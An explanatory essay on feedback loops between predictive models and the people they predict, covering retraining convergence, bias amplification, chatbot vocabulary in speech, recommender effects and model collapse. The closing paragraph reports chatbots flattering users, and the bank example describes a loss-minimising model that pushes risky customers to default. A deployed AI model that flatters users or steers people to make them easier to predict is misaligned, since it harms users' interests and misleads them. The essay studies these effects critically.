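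Suppose a charity publishes a forecast θ of the year's average donation in pounds, and the average turns out to be 10 + 0.5θ because donors partly follow the forecast. Before the charity published forecasts, the average was £10, so it forecasts £10 and the average rises to £15. It then forecasts £15 and the average is £17.50. The next averages are £18.75 and £19.38. Each round halves the remaining distance to £20, which is stable because 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20.

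If donors instead try to outdo the forecast, and the average is 10 + 1.2θ, the same procedure gives £22, £36.40 and £53.68. The forecasts get further from the results every year, at least until donors can't afford to give more.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if ε < γ/β. Here ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in θ, γ measures how sharply the error curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how fast the slope of the error can change. For squared error in this example, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. Retraining therefore converges with a coefficient of 0.5 but not with 1.2.

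Retraining can also produce a cycle. If a traffic app forecasts a jam on the main road, drivers may take side streets and leave the main road clear. When the app next forecasts a clear main road, they all go back and the jam returns.

Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, and the same equations can describe a bank. Suppose half of the bank's customers look risky and half look safe. The bank predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky customers, and their actual rate is 0.6 + 0.3θ. For the safe customers, the predicted rate is 0.5 − θ and the actual rate is 0.4 − 0.3θ.

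| Model | θ | Risky customers predicted to default | Risky customers who default | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.143 | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Most accurate | 0.25 | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The most accurate model exaggerates the difference between the groups. This makes people easier to predict, because more of the risky customers default and more of the safe ones repay. A bank that accounted for its influence on customers and cared only about prediction error would therefore choose the model that causes more of the risky customers to default.

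Perdomo and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the stable model is close to the most accurate one if people react weakly to the model used on them. In other cases, according to *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), the stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the most accurate one, and retraining can converge to the model with the largest error.

### Judgement

Glickman and Sharot (2024) measured one round of a feedback loop between people and AI in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these judgements, and it answered "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

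Another group of participants practised the task until they showed no overall bias. They then did 300 more trials, seeing the network's answer after giving their own. In the last block of trials, their first answers were "more sad" 61% of the time. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not become more biased.

The network exaggerated the bias because human judgements were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. When answers are random, the best guess is always the more common one, just as "train" is the best prediction every day for a commuter who takes the train on a random 73% of mornings. Some of the amplification therefore comes from asking the network for a single best guess.

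People's beliefs about the source also mattered. Those who saw the network's answers but thought they came from a person reached only 55%, and so did those who saw human answers labelled as AI.

When people judged the direction of moving dots, a program that was always right cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points, even though they gave their estimates before seeing the program's.

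Glickman and Sharot also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. White men appeared in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing some of these pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

The paper leaves open how long these effects last. It predicts that small errors will snowball, which is plausible, but nobody retrained the network on the more biased judgements, so the experiments do not show what a second round of training and use would do.

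### Speech and writing

Early versions of ChatGPT used words such as "delve" and "meticulous" much more than people did. Writers can paste these words into a document without adopting them, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have changed. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied such speech in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, and have since extended the study to 824,634 podcast episodes, some as recent as April 2026.

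Researchers compared each word's use with that of a synthetic control, a weighted mixture of words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids. They chose the mixture so that its use followed the same trend as the word's before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than expected from its control. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, although the rise was statistically clear for only 13.

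The use of "delve" then fell to 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts, and to 35% below in a sample from all categories. By then the word had become famous as a sign of AI writing, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less. Counting "delve" to detect the influence of chatbots would have worked for a while and then failed, partly because of a small looping effect in which people learned about the sign and stopped using the word as much.

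Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot always used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

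Some of the change in speech might have happened without chatbots. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also found a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted speech, but found that many of them were already becoming more common before 2022. Yakura and colleagues checked for this by repeating their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release, and on average found no acceleration at those dates.

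In written work the change is larger, and much of it comes directly from the software. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) estimates that 89% of open-access biomedical papers had such signs by December 2025. For example, if the trend from 2018 to 2022 had continued, the word "these" would have appeared in 33% of abstracts that month, but it appeared in 50%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained "these", at least (50 − 33)/(100 − 33), or 25%, of abstracts must have been AI-assisted. The 89% estimate comes from combining many words and searching whole papers.

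This method depends on an estimate of how people would now write without AI. Holzwarth and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate becomes less certain as people copy chatbots' style or avoid it.

The changes are also uneven and fairly narrow. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words became 15.1% more common in news writing on average between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while comparison words became 4.5% less common, but the AI-associated words declined in eight of the languages. In scientific writing, *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) puts the number of affected words at slightly over a thousand, a tiny share of the vocabulary. These word counts don't measure whether people's opinions have changed.

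### Recommendations and taste

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms tried to persuade people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities told viewers that it was time to sleep. It did this for a random tenth of its users, showing each at most one boosted video. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) report the results for a sample of 200,000 people in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher among users eligible for the boost than among the others. Eight weeks later, it was still 3.6% higher.

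Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had shown some users few celebrity videos, so it had little data on whether those users liked them. The reminders provided that data, and the recommender adjusted people's feeds. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommendations about games was 3.9% higher than in the comparison group, and the share about books was 2.4% lower.

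The changes in the feeds support this explanation, but it's harder to tell whether the recommender found tastes that people already had or helped to create new ones. Users watched a larger share of what it recommended in almost every category, which would fit either account. Luo and colleagues describe the outcome as a better match between users and content, although the campaign was meant to get people to sleep.

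In a 2023 experiment reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned US users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers found no significant effect on party allegiance or on hostility between the parties.

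Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were already using it. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm leads people to follow conservative activists, whom they keep following after it is switched off. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the study, so they may differ in other ways.

If this explanation is right, a company can't find out what people were like before it used its model by turning the model off. Perdomo and colleagues' framework leaves this possibility out because it assumes a given model always produces the same distribution of data, whatever models people have encountered before.

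### Models trained on the output of models

Language models affect their own future training data more directly, because people publish text that the models generate. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) uses the term "model collapse" for the gradual loss of information about the original data that can occur when models learn from the output of earlier models.

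When each model learns from the previous model's texts, rare things disappear first. Suppose one text in 1,000 contains a certain dialect word, and a model reproduces this rate exactly. If the next model learns from 1,000 of its texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. In that case, the next model will never produce the word, so its successors can't learn it either.

Shumailov and colleagues started with a small language model and a collection of Wikipedia articles, and used each model to generate the training data for the next. Later models were worse at predicting the real articles. When the researchers kept 10% of the original data in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

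In the version without original data, each round's output replaced all earlier data, which developers have little reason to do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with adding the new output to the existing data. Small language models trained on short stories got worse when new data replaced the old, but not when it was added to the old.

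In a simple linear model, if new data replace the old, the error grows in proportion to the number of generations, so after ten generations it is ten times the original error. If data accumulate, the second generation adds at most a quarter of the original error, the third a ninth, and so on. The total error therefore never exceeds about 1.64 times the original, however many generations follow.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that the damage generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share shrinks to zero. It compares these mixtures with the same amount of purely real data, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing, so the two findings are compatible. A model could be permanently a little worse than one trained on real data without getting worse in each generation. However, *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows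 that accumulation can't improve performance from one generation to the next.

Researchers are still working out how much human data is needed to prevent model collapse. *Position* (2025) says that keeping a constant share of real data is enough to avoid collapse in some settings but isn't necessary. In *Preventing Model Collapse*, Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) prove new guarantees about the minimum rate of fresh human data needed, and find that this rate differs from what earlier work implied. They also note that developers now routinely train language models on synthetic data. Models have kept improving, so the prediction that such data would soon ruin them looks wrong.

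Training on fresh human data does not fully remove the influence of language models from a model of people. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer independent of language models. A model trained on the speech of people who say "meticulous" because of a chatbot may accurately predict how people talk now, but it would be poorer evidence of how they would talk without chatbots.

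### Retraining as a remedy

Regularly retraining models on recent data is a common answer to these problems. It works well when people change for reasons unrelated to the model, and slowly enough that the data still describes them. After a new bus line opens, for example, a few weeks of journeys will show who uses it.

Retraining can make performative predictions, which change the behaviour they predict, accurate if people react weakly. Suppose a charity forecasts an average donation of £θ, and its donors respond by giving an average of £(10 + 0.5θ). Retraining eventually brings the forecast to £20, which is accurate, but £10 of that is the effect of the forecast. If another charity's donors ignored forecasts and always gave £20, its latest records would look the same. The first charity could look back and see that donations rose along with its forecasts, but donations might have been rising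 anyway.

To separate the two causes, the charity could withhold its forecast from a random group of donors. Suppose its first forecast is £10, and donors who see it give £16 on average. If those who don't see it give £11, then £1 of the £6 increase would have happened anyway and the forecast caused the other £5. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) is about detecting this kind of change in data that arrive continuously.

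The comparison works only if the forecast doesn't affect the group that never sees it, for example through conversations with other donors. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a similar problem on online platforms. A company usually tests a new recommender on a small share of its users while the old one serves everyone else. The old recommender influences which posts become popular, what people create, and the data used to train future models, so the test may give a misleading estimate of what would happen if everyone had the new one.

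More frequent retraining doesn't help when people react too strongly to a forecast. If donors give 10 + 1.2θ when a charity publishes a forecast of θ, updating the forecast every month instead of every year only makes it diverge sooner. No positive forecast would be accurate once published, so the charity would have to keep its forecast private.

The charity could also model how donors react to its forecast. A program with the fixed rule 10 + 0.5θ could calculate that £20 is the stable forecast without retraining. To learn the 0.5 reliably, the charity would have to show different forecasts to different donors. Even then, the 0.5 might change if donors found out the charity was experimenting on them.

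The accuracy of a retrained model also doesn't show whether the change it caused was good. An average donation of £20 may be better than £10 if donors can afford it, but a forecast of £20 would be just as accurate if they were going into debt.

Users' approval is not a reliable guide to whether a model is helping them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering answers from chatbots made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others. People still trusted and preferred the flattering chatbots, so retraining chatbots on their ratings would probably produce more flattery. A developer would also have to measure outcomes that ratings leave out, such as whether users made up with their friends.
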